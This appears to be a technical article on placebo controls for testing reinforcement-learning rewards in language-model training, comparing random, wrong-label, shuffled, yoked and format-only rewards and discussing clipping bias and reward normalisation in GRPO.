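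Shao and colleagues suggest two ways in which rewarding wrong answers could still teach something useful. Many of the wrong labels are close to the true answer, so the reward may reinforce reasoning that is mostly correct. A rollout also needs a readable final answer to match the label, so the reward partly acts as a format reward. The choice of labels adds a third way. Each label is the model's most common answer, so the reward reinforces answers the model already tends to give, as a majority-vote reward does. This choice also limits training to questions that the majority got wrong.

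Using arbitrary numbers as labels would not solve the problem. Almost no rollout would match them, so nearly every group would receive only zeros and the placebo would become a constant reward.

### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues compared these placebos with two informative rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. They kept the other training settings the same. Before training, they measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500 at 49.4%.

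| Reward | What earned a 1 | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The commonest of 64 answers sampled before training | 76.4% | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | A majority answer known to be wrong | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with γ = 0.5 | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 |
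| Format only | Any non-empty answer box | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 |

The majority-vote reward raises the score by 27.1 points, which is 5.7 points more than the random-reward placebo and only 3.0 more than the wrong-label placebo. With 500 test problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The size of the reward-specific gain also depends on when training stops. At step 150, the ground-truth reward led the random reward by 13.2 points and the format-only reward by 6.8. By step 300, its lead over the random reward had shrunk to 7.7 points, and its lead over the format-only reward had grown to 15.3. The random run kept improving between these steps while the format-only run lost 8.2 points, so the random reward became the stronger placebo. A study that reports only its last checkpoint can therefore make a reward look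 much better or worse than the whole curve would.

The three placebo rewards produced nearly equal gains on the 2024 AIME problems, with 10.3 points for the format-only reward and 10.2 each for the wrong-label and random rewards. The ground-truth reward produced a gain of 15.3 points, and its advantage was clearer on the newer 2025 problems.

Shao and colleagues also varied γ, the probability of a random reward, testing 0, 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With γ = 0, every rollout received zero reward and the model did not improve, as the formula predicts. With each of the other values, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated at first and then rose by 15 to 20 points, though some values took longer than others. The improvement therefore required rewards that varied within groups, but not a particular nonzero value of γ.

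### When a random reward carries no information

Mao and colleagues proved a theorem that makes "no information" precise. Let R be the reward for a rollout, C whether the rollout is correct, X the question, and H the whole history of training up to that point. If the program draws each reward with a fixed probability, independently of the question, the rollout and the history, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

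The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Someone who already knew the question and the training history would learn nothing from the reward about whether the rollout was correct.

The theorem also covers the run as a whole. If two random-reward runs start from the same model and get the same random draws, they produce the same trained model, even if one run's checker accepts 15 as the answer to a question and the other's accepts 12. In each round, both runs pick the same question, sample the same rollouts, draw the same rewards and make the same update, so they begin the next round in the same state. Any improvement must therefore have come about without the reward indicating which answers were right.

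This holds only if no other decision in training depends on the checker. Suppose a researcher saves the model every ten steps for 300 steps and keeps the version with the highest accuracy. A different checker might have led to a different choice, so correct answers have influenced the result. They also influence it if the researcher stops when accuracy peaks, or drops questions during training because the model always solves them. Researchers can still record accuracy during the run, as long as nothing in the training depends on it. A safe procedure is to fix the number of steps in advance and report the average over all runs.

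Mao and colleagues also bound how much information such a choice can add. Choosing one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight runs and about 4.9 for thirty checkpoints. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The theorem does not cover what happened before the run. If someone chose the starting model or the learning rate by its test accuracy, the set-up already contains information from the test.

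The argument about identical runs works for any reward that a program computes without the checker, including a format-only reward. The equation does not hold for a format-only reward, because a box in the answer may well help predict whether the answer is correct, even though the program never consulted the key. A reward can therefore be computed without the answers and still be related to correctness, and only the random reward is unrelated to it.

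### Shuffling the new reward within a question

Besides lacking the new reward's information, a random reward may be higher or lower on average, take different values, and produce updates on different questions. Shuffling the new reward removes these other differences. The program calculates the new reward for all the rollouts of one question, then randomly reassigns those values among the same rollouts before computing the advantages.

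Suppose a judge model scores eight rollouts from 0 to 10, and that only A, B and C contain sound reasoning:

| Rollout | Judge's score | Advantage | Shuffled score | Advantage after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 8 | +1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| B (sound) | 7 | +1.0 | 3 | −1.0 |
| C (sound) | 7 | +1.0 | 8 | +1.5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |
| E | 4 | −0.5 | 7 | +1.0 |
| F | 4 | −0.5 | 5 | 0 |
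| G | 3 | −1.0 | 7 | +1.0 |
| H | 2 | −1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 40 in both columns, so the mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32 in both, so the standard deviation is √(32/8) = 2. The shuffle therefore keeps the same eight advantages but attaches them to different rollouts. The average advantage of the sound rollouts falls from +1.17 to 0. A different shuffle could give them a positive or negative average, but each rollout's advantage averages zero over all possible shuffles.

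*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of the advantages depends only on how many rollouts in the group succeeded. Shuffling the rewards within the group doesn't change that number, so it preserves the size of the advantages.

A shuffled ground-truth reward keeps information about the question. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, it still produces no update. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model sometimes solves. Identifying those questions requires the answer key, so the no-information theorem does not apply to this reward. Shuffling is useful for testing whether the reward picks out the right rollouts, because the shuffled and unshuffled runs select questions by the same rule.

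The placebo must shuffle rewards only among rollouts for the same question. If one question has eight correct rollouts and another has none, mixing their rewards would create differences within both groups and produce updates where the real reward produces none. The shuffle must also be able to leave a reward with its original rollout. If a group has one correct rollout and the program always moves its reward to another, the placebo rewards only wrong answers in that group.

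### Scrambling labels is a different placebo

Researchers sometimes scramble the training labels instead, giving each question another question's answer. This can still teach the model to favor the most common answer. If 70% of the labels in a data set are "refuse", a model can match 70% of the scrambled labels by always refusing.

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim, first on written examples and then with GRPO. A placebo model was trained the same way, but with claims and answers mismatched. Forty test prompts pressed each model to act on a flawed analysis. The model trained on correct pairings properly refused every time, the untrained model 25% of the time, and the placebo model 5%. The placebo model also rejected 91% of 281 sound claims, while the untrained model rejected 9%.

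Yin had expected the placebo to stay within ten points of the untrained model. The placebo lowered performance instead, so the gain is 95 points over the placebo but 75 over the untrained model. Because a large reward-specific gain can come partly from a damaging placebo, researchers should report how the placebo model changed from the untrained model, and they need a reliable way to measure that change. An automatic judge rated 56% of the placebo model's answers as correct, but only 5% were rated correct in two masked rating sessions with language models.

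### Yoked rewards

A yoked placebo uses two copies of a model. The first earns its rewards with its own answers. The second receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers.

This yoked design comes from experiments on learned helplessness. One dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same number and length of shocks but had a panel that did nothing. The psychologist Russell Church had already identified a weakness of yoked designs in 1964. The shocks end when the first animal acts, so their timing suits that animal better than its partner, and testing more pairs does not remove this bias. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, points out that two copies of a language model avoid the problem because they start out identical.

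Schulz trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. Answering B, then A usually earned a reward, and starting with B carried a small penalty. Across eight pairs, the copies whose answers counted gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies, which received their partners' rewards, gave it in 634. Yoking matches the rewards within a pair but not the answers the copies practise, and here those answers differed greatly. The yoked copies had mainly learned to avoid the penalty.

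In Schulz's second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order, with two rewards in every batch of eight. For one copy the rewards always followed B, then A, and for the other they went to randomly chosen answers. The first copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, with an average advantage of 8.7 percentage points early in that training. This shows that the assignment of rewards affects a model even when the answers and the number of rewards are the same. It is not a reward-specific gain in the usual sense, because Schulz measured how well the models learned afterwards.

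In training on mathematics, the yoked model would answer the same questions as its twin and receive the twin's eight rewards for each one. This differs from a shuffle mainly as training proceeds. Suppose the new reward works and the share of the twin's rollouts that earn a reward rises from 25% to 90%. In a shuffled run, the rewards come from the placebo model's own answers, so the share may stay near 25%. The yoked run receives the twin's rising share, including late groups in which all but one rollout earns a reward and that one has a strongly negative advantage.

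However, yoked rewards match the yoked model's own abilities less well. Once the main run's model always solves a question, the yoked model gets no update from that question, even if it still fails it half the time. A study can use both placebos, since a yoked run needs little beyond the main run's stored rewards.

### A placebo ladder for an auxiliary loss

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* shows how a series of placebos can overturn an explanation. The experiment tested an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective used alongside the reward. An agent based on Qwen3-4B learned household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. Besides the usual GRPO updates, the auxiliary loss trained the model to reproduce a short description of what the agent would observe next. If this helped because the agent was learning how its world works, true descriptions should have helped more than false ones.

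| Extra training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| A second pass over the same data, with no target text | 48.6% |
| Random words without the prediction format | 67.9% |
| True descriptions | 68.6% |
| True descriptions moved to the wrong steps | 81.4% |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% |

These scores come from a final test on 140 games, with one run per row. They differ from the averages recorded during training, most of all in the last row, where the training average was 73.4%. The true descriptions raised success by 25.7 points. Doubling the passes over the data brought no measurable gain, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Random words without the format matched the true descriptions, and both placebos that kept the format scored higher, so the comparison gives no evidence that the improvement came from the descriptions' content. The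 paper attributes it to the extra training on target text, which seems to have made learning more stable.

The order of the top rows is less certain. The paper treats a gap as firm only if it is at least 25 points and the error ranges don't overlap, and random words beat true descriptions by only 18.5 points. In a repeat with another seed, true descriptions again scored lower, at 57.9% against 67.9% for shuffled ones. Content may also affect the risk that a run fails. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on true descriptions ended with no successes, while the single shuffled run reached 79.3%.

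These results do not carry over directly to rewards. In the same study, using prediction accuracy as a reward under standard GRPO reduced the agent's success to nearly zero. Replacing that reward with random numbers of the same variance only roughly halved success. Some of the damage therefore came from the added variance, and the rest required a signal that the agent could learn to exploit.

### Matching the placebo to the new reward

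A placebo should differ from the new reward only in the information under test, and four properties need particular care.

**Rate.** The placebo should reward as many rollouts as the new reward does on each question. If a model always solves half of the training questions and never solves the rest, the ground-truth reward averages 50%, but no group contains both right and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing. A random reward with γ = 0.5 has the same average but produces updates on 99% of the questions. *SCOPE-RL* defines a useful number to report, the share of questions whose rewards vary within the group.

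**Variance.** *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) analyses a simplified GRPO without clipping and finds that updates are strongest where rewards vary most. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is when half the group succeeds. The analysis uses the sum of the positive advantages as a proxy for update strength, and in a group of eight this sum is 4.0 with four successes, 3.5 with two and 2.6 with one. A fifty-fifty random reward may therefore produce stronger updates than a real reward that few rollouts earn. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the placebo has to match the distribution of rewards within groups as well as the overall variance. Shuffling the real rewards within each group does this automatically.

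**Length preference.** Many rewards favour long or short answers. An ordinary shuffle removes that preference along with everything else, so a gain over the shuffled reward might come from length alone. Shuffling only among rollouts of similar length avoids this problem. In the judge example, suppose A to D are long and E to H are short. Shuffling the scores within each half keeps the average advantage at +0.875 for long answers and −0.875 for short ones, but the scores no longer favour the better answers within each half. Format preferences can be handled the same way, by shuffling only among rollouts with the same layout.

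**Compute.** Two runs with the same number of questions, rollouts and updates may still use different amounts of computation if one model starts to write longer answers, so the report should include the total number of tokens. If the new method adds training passes, the placebo should have them too, as in the second row of the ALFWorld table. Calls to a judge model matter less, because they don't change the model being trained unless the method also uses their results to select data or checkpoints.

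### What a win over each placebo rules out

Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods against several controls, including format-only and random rewards. Each control eliminates different explanations:

| The new reward beats | What this rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A constant reward | Effects unrelated to the reward, such as an extra loss term | Any effect of training with rewards that vary |
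| A random reward | That any varying reward would have done as well | Format, length, the rate of reward, the choice of questions |
| A format-only reward | That the requested layout was enough | Length, style, the rate of reward, the choice of questions |
| A shuffled reward | That the rate, spread or choice of questions was enough | Format, length, style |
| A reward shuffled among rollouts of similar format and length | That these surface features were enough | Subtler features, such as a confident tone |
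| A yoked reward | That the sequence of rewards over time was enough | Format, length, style |

Beating a random reward is comparatively weak evidence that a reward measures reasoning. A reward could beat a random one merely by favouring complete answers, or by happening to concentrate training on useful questions. A format-only placebo tests the first explanation but ignores which questions the real reward selects. A shuffled placebo tests the second, but an ordinary shuffle removes the preference for good formatting, so neither placebo can replace the other.

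Beating a less informative placebo is a weaker result, but it may be harder to achieve. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the random reward outscored the format-only reward by 7.6 points at step 300, so a new reward that reached 68% would have beaten the format-only reward, which is the more informative placebo, but lost to the random one. That would not be good evidence that the new reward caused its gain, because random rewards achieved more with the same training. The safest approach is to report the gain over every placebo and base the main claim on the smallest gain.

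Schulz suggests a further test, which is to randomly reassign the rewards for a growing share of the training questions. Schulz proposed it for studying later learning, but it also works for benchmark scores. If a gain depends on the reward's information, it should shrink as more rewards are scrambled. If the score is the same with 0%, 50% and 100% of questions scrambled, the assignment of rewards to rollouts made no measurable difference.

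## Why a reward without information can still change a model

Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, even though they were unrelated to the quality of the rollouts. Simple theory predicts that random rewards cause no change on average. Proposed explanations for the rise involve the training algorithm, the starting model and the training questions, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. Whatever caused the rise may also affect training with an informative reward, so a study of a new reward has to account for it.

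### The expected update is zero

Let yᵢ be a rollout and ∇log π(yᵢ) the change in the model's parameters that would make it more likely. GRPO multiplies that change by the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ. Under random rewards, two lines give the average result:

A₁ + … + Aₙ = 0 in every group, and every rollout has the same prospects, so E[Aᵢ] = 0

E[Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)] = E[Aᵢ] × E[∇log π(yᵢ)] = 0

The second line holds because the rewards do not depend on what the rollouts contain. If an algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its average update equals the true direction of improvement, it should therefore leave average performance roughly unchanged.

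This applies to the average over many runs. A single run receives one particular sequence of random rewards, and each update moves the model a little. Shao and colleagues made eight updates in each of 300 training steps, and those 2,400 updates could take one run well above its starting score and another well below it. A single rising curve is therefore compatible with the theory, but a rise in the average over many seeds needs an explanation.

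The theory also concerns the average change in the parameters, which can differ slightly from the average change in accuracy. For example, suppose a model's only parameter is its log-odds of answering correctly, and its accuracy starts at 20%. If a random step raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 with equal probability, accuracy becomes 40.5% or 8.4%, which averages 24.4%. From 80%, the same step lowers the average to 75.6%. Noise alone can therefore shift average accuracy, but only slightly, because real updates are far smaller and the effect shrinks quickly as updates get smaller.

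### How clipping treats common and rare tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to clipping. Their version of GRPO maximises the objective

J = E[ Σₜ min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

where ρₜ is the probability of token t under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

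The ratio moves away from 1 because the algorithm updates the model several times before it collects new rollouts. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 questions, and split them into eight batches with an update after each. The ratio is always 1 for the first batch. By the eighth, seven updates have changed the model, and the ratio for some tokens may be outside the range.

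Once a ratio passes a limit, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction, so the token contributes nothing to the update. Movement back towards the range still counts. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally strong on average, which gives the following pattern:

| Ratio ρ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect |
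|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token's probability | None | Upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers it | Downward |

The average effect outside the permitted range has strength μ, which is half the mean absolute value of the advantages. For groups of 16 and a reward probability of 0.5, μ is about 0.48. Clipping therefore turns a signal that averages zero into one that tends to move each token's probability back into its permitted range.

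That range restricts common tokens much less than rare ones. If a token's old probability was 0.9, the upper limit is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so its probability can rise all the way to 1 without a downward correction. If the old probability was 0.01, the upper limit is 0.012, so the correction begins after a gain of 0.002. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. This improves accuracy if those tendencies lead to correct answers, as writing code did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

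Clipping also applies at the lower limits, where its corrections push probabilities up. Language models set probabilities through scores that behave like log-odds. The common token's log-odds have to fall by 1.25 before its probability reaches the lower limit of 0.72. The rare token's log-odds only have to rise by 0.18 to reach its upper limit, or fall by 0.23 to reach its lower one. Clipping should therefore act mostly on rare tokens, and if rises and falls are equally likely, it will push their probabilities down slightly more often than up. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so common tokens gain what rare ones lose. The imbalance is small, and whether it can account for 20 points of accuracy is an open question.

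### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways. The first was to delete the clip function from the code. The other two kept the function but allowed only one update per set of rollouts, so the ratio was always 1 and nothing was clipped. One of these put all 1,024 rollouts into a single batch, and the other sampled rollouts for only eight questions at a time.

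The average probability of the model's tokens rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it. The model's use of code also rose with clipping. None of the unclipped runs in the main comparison reproduced the accuracy gain within 650 steps. Over several seeds, clipped runs improved consistently, while unclipped runs showed no meaningful improvement on average.

The three methods also differed in how much their results varied across seeds. The runs with one update per set of rollouts were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. Deleting the clip function kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy. This comparison is the best matched but also the noisiest, and it shows that a model can improve under random rewards without clipping. Shao and colleagues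 suggest that the random rewards reinforced useful behavior by chance in the successful runs.

The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 presents clipping bias as the explanation.

### Algorithms that stayed flat

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four algorithms with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH problem collection. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, approximate the true direction of improvement without clipping.

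RLOO subtracts from each rollout's reward the mean reward of the other rollouts in its group, and does not divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, a correct one gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. REBEL trains the model so that the change in the relative log-probability of two answers to the same question predicts the difference in their rewards, multiplied by a step size. Under random rewards, the reward difference averages zero for every pair of answers, so the best fit is to leave the model unchanged.

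With both algorithms, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards but rose under ground-truth rewards, so the model was able to learn in this set-up. Under random rewards, accuracy changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses the same kind of clipping and a learned estimate of the expected reward. With GRPO, accuracy rose for one seed and fell for another.

Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms without language, on a two-armed bandit, where a program repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. Both options had the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which RLOO derives, showed no such preference. A bandit has no pretraining or memorised test problems, so the preference must come from the algorithm.

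GRPO differs from RLOO in both its clipping and its division by the standard deviation, and Oertell and colleagues do not say which causes the effect. In this special case, the derivation of the zero average still holds after the division, because chance determines both the rewards and their standard deviation. This suggests that clipping is the more likely source of a consistent drift. PPO, which has clipping but not GRPO's group scaling, also changed the model.

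The language-model results are harder to interpret as evidence of bias. A consistent bias should move the same model in the same direction whatever the seed, but GRPO moved it in different directions with different seeds. This looks more like large random movement, perhaps with a consistent drift that a few seeds are not enough to detect. Oertell and colleagues also used different settings from Shao and colleagues: a learning rate one fifth as high, batches of 64 instead of 128, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout. All of these affect how far and how erratically a model moves.

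### The objection that clipping is too rare

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly all of Shao and colleagues' settings. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. Across repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

The only setting they report changing is the prompt, which told the model to put its final answer in a box. They say Shao and colleagues left this instruction out, but Shao and colleagues describe using the official Qwen2.5-Math prompt, which includes it. The disagreement could matter because this model is so sensitive to prompts, and it can be resolved only by comparing the two groups' exact inputs.

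Chen and colleagues also calculated that, for a rollout of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped term in the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

That conclusion does not follow from the comparison, because the calculation ignores the sign of each term. Under random rewards, the unclipped term is equally likely to push in either direction, so its contributions largely cancel over many rollouts, while a systematic drift accumulates. If the random part has size 17 per rollout and the drift has size 1, after n rollouts the random part is about 17√n and the drift is n. The drift is larger once n exceeds 17² = 289, and Shao and colleagues used 1,024 rollouts in a single training step.

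This example assumes that the whole clipping correction pushes in one direction, which is unlikely. Three hundred steps contain about 307,000 rollouts, and the square root of that is 554. For the drift to overtake the noise by then, about 17/554 ≈ 3% of the correction has to be systematic. But the ratio of 17 is only a lower bound, and if the true ratio is 170, the required share is 31%. The calculation also compares terms of the objective, and the parameters may respond more strongly to one than to the other. Nobody has measured the systematic share, so comparing sizes neither proves nor rules out the clipping explanation.

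The unclipped runs are a stronger objection, because a gain that occurs without clipping must have another cause. Shao and colleagues saw some gains in these runs but no improvement on average, while Chen and colleagues often found an improvement.

Despite their dispute, the two groups' results partly agree. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Entropy fell steadily with clipping, which fits the rising token probabilities that Shao and colleagues observed, but rose without clipping. Chen and colleagues also derived the expected change in entropy for one unclipped update. In a choice between two options, entropy is expected to fall if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82 and to rise if its probability is above that. A model that is already confident therefore tends to become less so under unclipped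 random rewards.

Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. Clipping appears to make a model's common behaviors more common, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better score.

Clipping also stabilises training, which complicates these experiments. Chen and colleagues removed clipping when they trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates grew out of control and the score dropped sharply. Stopping at step 100 would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from stopping at step 200.

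### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards suit strong models because fewer of the rewards go to wrong answers. Their reward-misalignment model defines damage as the reinforcement that correct rollouts lose when rewards are assigned at random instead of by the answer key. They calculate reinforcement by subtracting the group's mean reward from each correct rollout's reward and adding up the results. In a group of G rollouts with c correct, the ground-truth reward gives a total of c(G − c)/G, and the damage is how far the total under random rewards falls short of this.

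| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Total under the ground-truth reward | Average total under random rewards | Average damage | Standard deviation of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The damage is smaller and varies less for a model that gets 14 of 16 rollouts right than for one that gets 8 right. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that accuracy fluctuates more in models that start near 50% than in those that start near 70%. They also prove that wrongly rewarded answers account for a shrinking part of the damage as the share of correct rollouts rises above half.

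This calculation can help explain why some runs are steadier, but not why average accuracy rises. As the table shows, the average damage always equals the ground-truth total, so the average push towards correct answers is zero at every level of ability. A strong model loses less because its ground-truth total is smaller. The damage is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct rollouts loses as much as one with 14.

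The experiments do show a link between a model's strength and its improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved under clipped random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did without clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B gained steadily at first. These models also differ in size, family and earlier training, so something other than strength may explain the link.

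### Identical rollouts, different results

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of rollout quality from the effect of the model being trained. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of general pretraining and one saved 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later phase with more carefully chosen text. Each version generated a set of rollouts. Both versions then trained on both sets, with the same random rewards attached to the same rollouts, and neither generated new rollouts during training. The test used synthetic arithmetic problems, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of model and rollout set.

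| Source of the rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before training | Mean gain (points) | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, the correct answers and accidental rewards were the same for both versions, so the damage Chen and colleagues calculate was also the same. But the mid-training version gained more on average from both sets. The rollouts also mattered, since both versions gained more from the set the mid-training version generated.

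The comparison that used mid-training rollouts is the more convincing of the two. In the other, the 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, but the run that ended at 80.0% accounts for 66.5 of those points. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average. With the mid-training rollouts, the gains were more widespread, and the mean gain without the best run is still about 11.7 points.

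Mao and colleagues present this as evidence against earlier explanations, including clipping. It is good evidence that rollout quality does not fully explain the results. It is weaker evidence against clipping, which depends on the probabilities that the model in training gives to each token. Two versions with different probabilities could reach the clipping limits on different tokens even with identical rollouts. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with clipping switched off.

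Some models in the experiment improved greatly even though they trained on fixed texts. Large gains therefore don't require the feedback loop that people often propose, in which a model writes more and more answers in its preferred style and random rewards reinforce them. Such a loop may still enlarge gains elsewhere.

Random rewards can also raise accuracy when there are no correct solutions to reward. Mao and colleagues showed this by replacing the questions with random tokens. Accuracy could still rise, but only if the prompt kept its maths instruction, which was to show the reasoning and put a number on a marked final line. Training on such prompts can reinforce working step by step or finishing in the right format, and both can help on a real problem. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They accept that the improvement could be superficial. For example,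 the models may have become more reliable at producing answers they could already find.

### The choice of training questions

The maths instruction is one example of how training inputs shape the result. Clay and colleagues varied the inputs on a larger scale, training models on either a narrow or a broad set of prompts and giving each rollout a random reward between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the narrow set was 100 mathematics questions from DeepScaleR, and the broad set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

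Training on the narrow set raised accuracy on MATH and on AMC, another set of competition problems. Training on the broad set barely improved accuracy on MATH and lowered it on AMC. Entropy stayed low in the narrow run, but in the broad run it jumped at the first step and remained high. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on one subject strengthen the answers a model already tends to give there, while random rewards on everything gradually erase what it has learned.

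OLMo 3, a model without Qwen's strong mathematical habits, did badly on both kinds of prompt. The results below are for a version that had already learned from written examples of good answers:

| Test | Before training | After about 400 steps on 100 maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | about 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | about 79% | 77% |

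Scores fell mostly in the subject of the training questions. When this version trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed at around step 400, just as entropy rose sharply. An earlier version of OLMo 3 deteriorated sooner, and a more thoroughly trained version deteriorated later.

On the 100 maths questions, OLMo 3's entropy fell slightly while its GSM8K score dropped by more than 50 points. The result also counts against a simple rule that strong models benefit, since OLMo 3 started at 86% on GSM8K. But its training questions may have been harder than GSM8K, so its accuracy on them would be a fairer measure of its strength.

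The narrow and broad sets differ in both subject and size, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. The run by Shao and colleagues produced large gains using 64 mathematics questions at each of 300 steps, or up to 19,200 different questions. Large gains therefore don't require a small, repeated set. Subject seems to matter more than size for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a proper test would compare 100 with 10,000 mathematics questions, and 10,000 mathematics questions with 10,000 mixed ones.

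### Small added terms in a combined reward

Many proposals keep the ground-truth reward and add the new signal with a small coefficient, such as 0.1 or 0.01. The small coefficient is meant to keep correctness dominant and let the new signal guide the model only a little, but dividing by the standard deviation can defeat this purpose.

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus λ times a score for style, and that four rollouts have style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If every rollout is wrong, style accounts for all the differences in the group:

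| Group | λ | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four wrong | 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| All four wrong | 0.001 | 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| First one correct | 0.1 | 1.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | +1.73, −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 |

Making the coefficient 100 times smaller doesn't change the normalized rewards in the all-wrong group, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. If one rollout is correct, correctness determines almost all of the normalized reward, and style has the small influence the designer intended. If all four are correct, the problem returns because they differ only in style.

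Groups of this kind are common. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct one. Those groups come from the hardest questions, and on them the model trains on the added term alone, at full strength.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* states this as a general result and tests it with agents on household tasks. The added term rewarded the agent for predicting what it would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages grew to similar sizes and the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Their predictions became almost perfect because they had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents without the added term. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed also helped, but left success 9.9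 points lower.

The coefficient cancels only while the added term causes most of the variation within a group. If a penalty for invalid actions varies more, the penalty dominates. Implementations also add a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small coefficient would lose its effect. In these experiments the constant was one millionth, far below any coefficient a researcher is likely to choose.

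A small coefficient is therefore not evidence that a new term had little effect. A gain from the combined reward also doesn't show that the term's content helped, because uninformative noise in its place would receive the same full weight. A suitable placebo shuffles only the added term's values within each group and leaves the ground-truth part unchanged.

### Checking the algorithm in a study of a new reward

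A study should first train models with random rewards, using the same algorithm, questions and settings as for the new reward, and repeat this over several seeds. If the average result stays flat but individual runs vary widely, the main danger is that a run's result is due to chance. If the average moves, the set-up itself favours some behaviour, and a researcher who compares the trained model with the untrained one will mistake that change for an effect of the reward.

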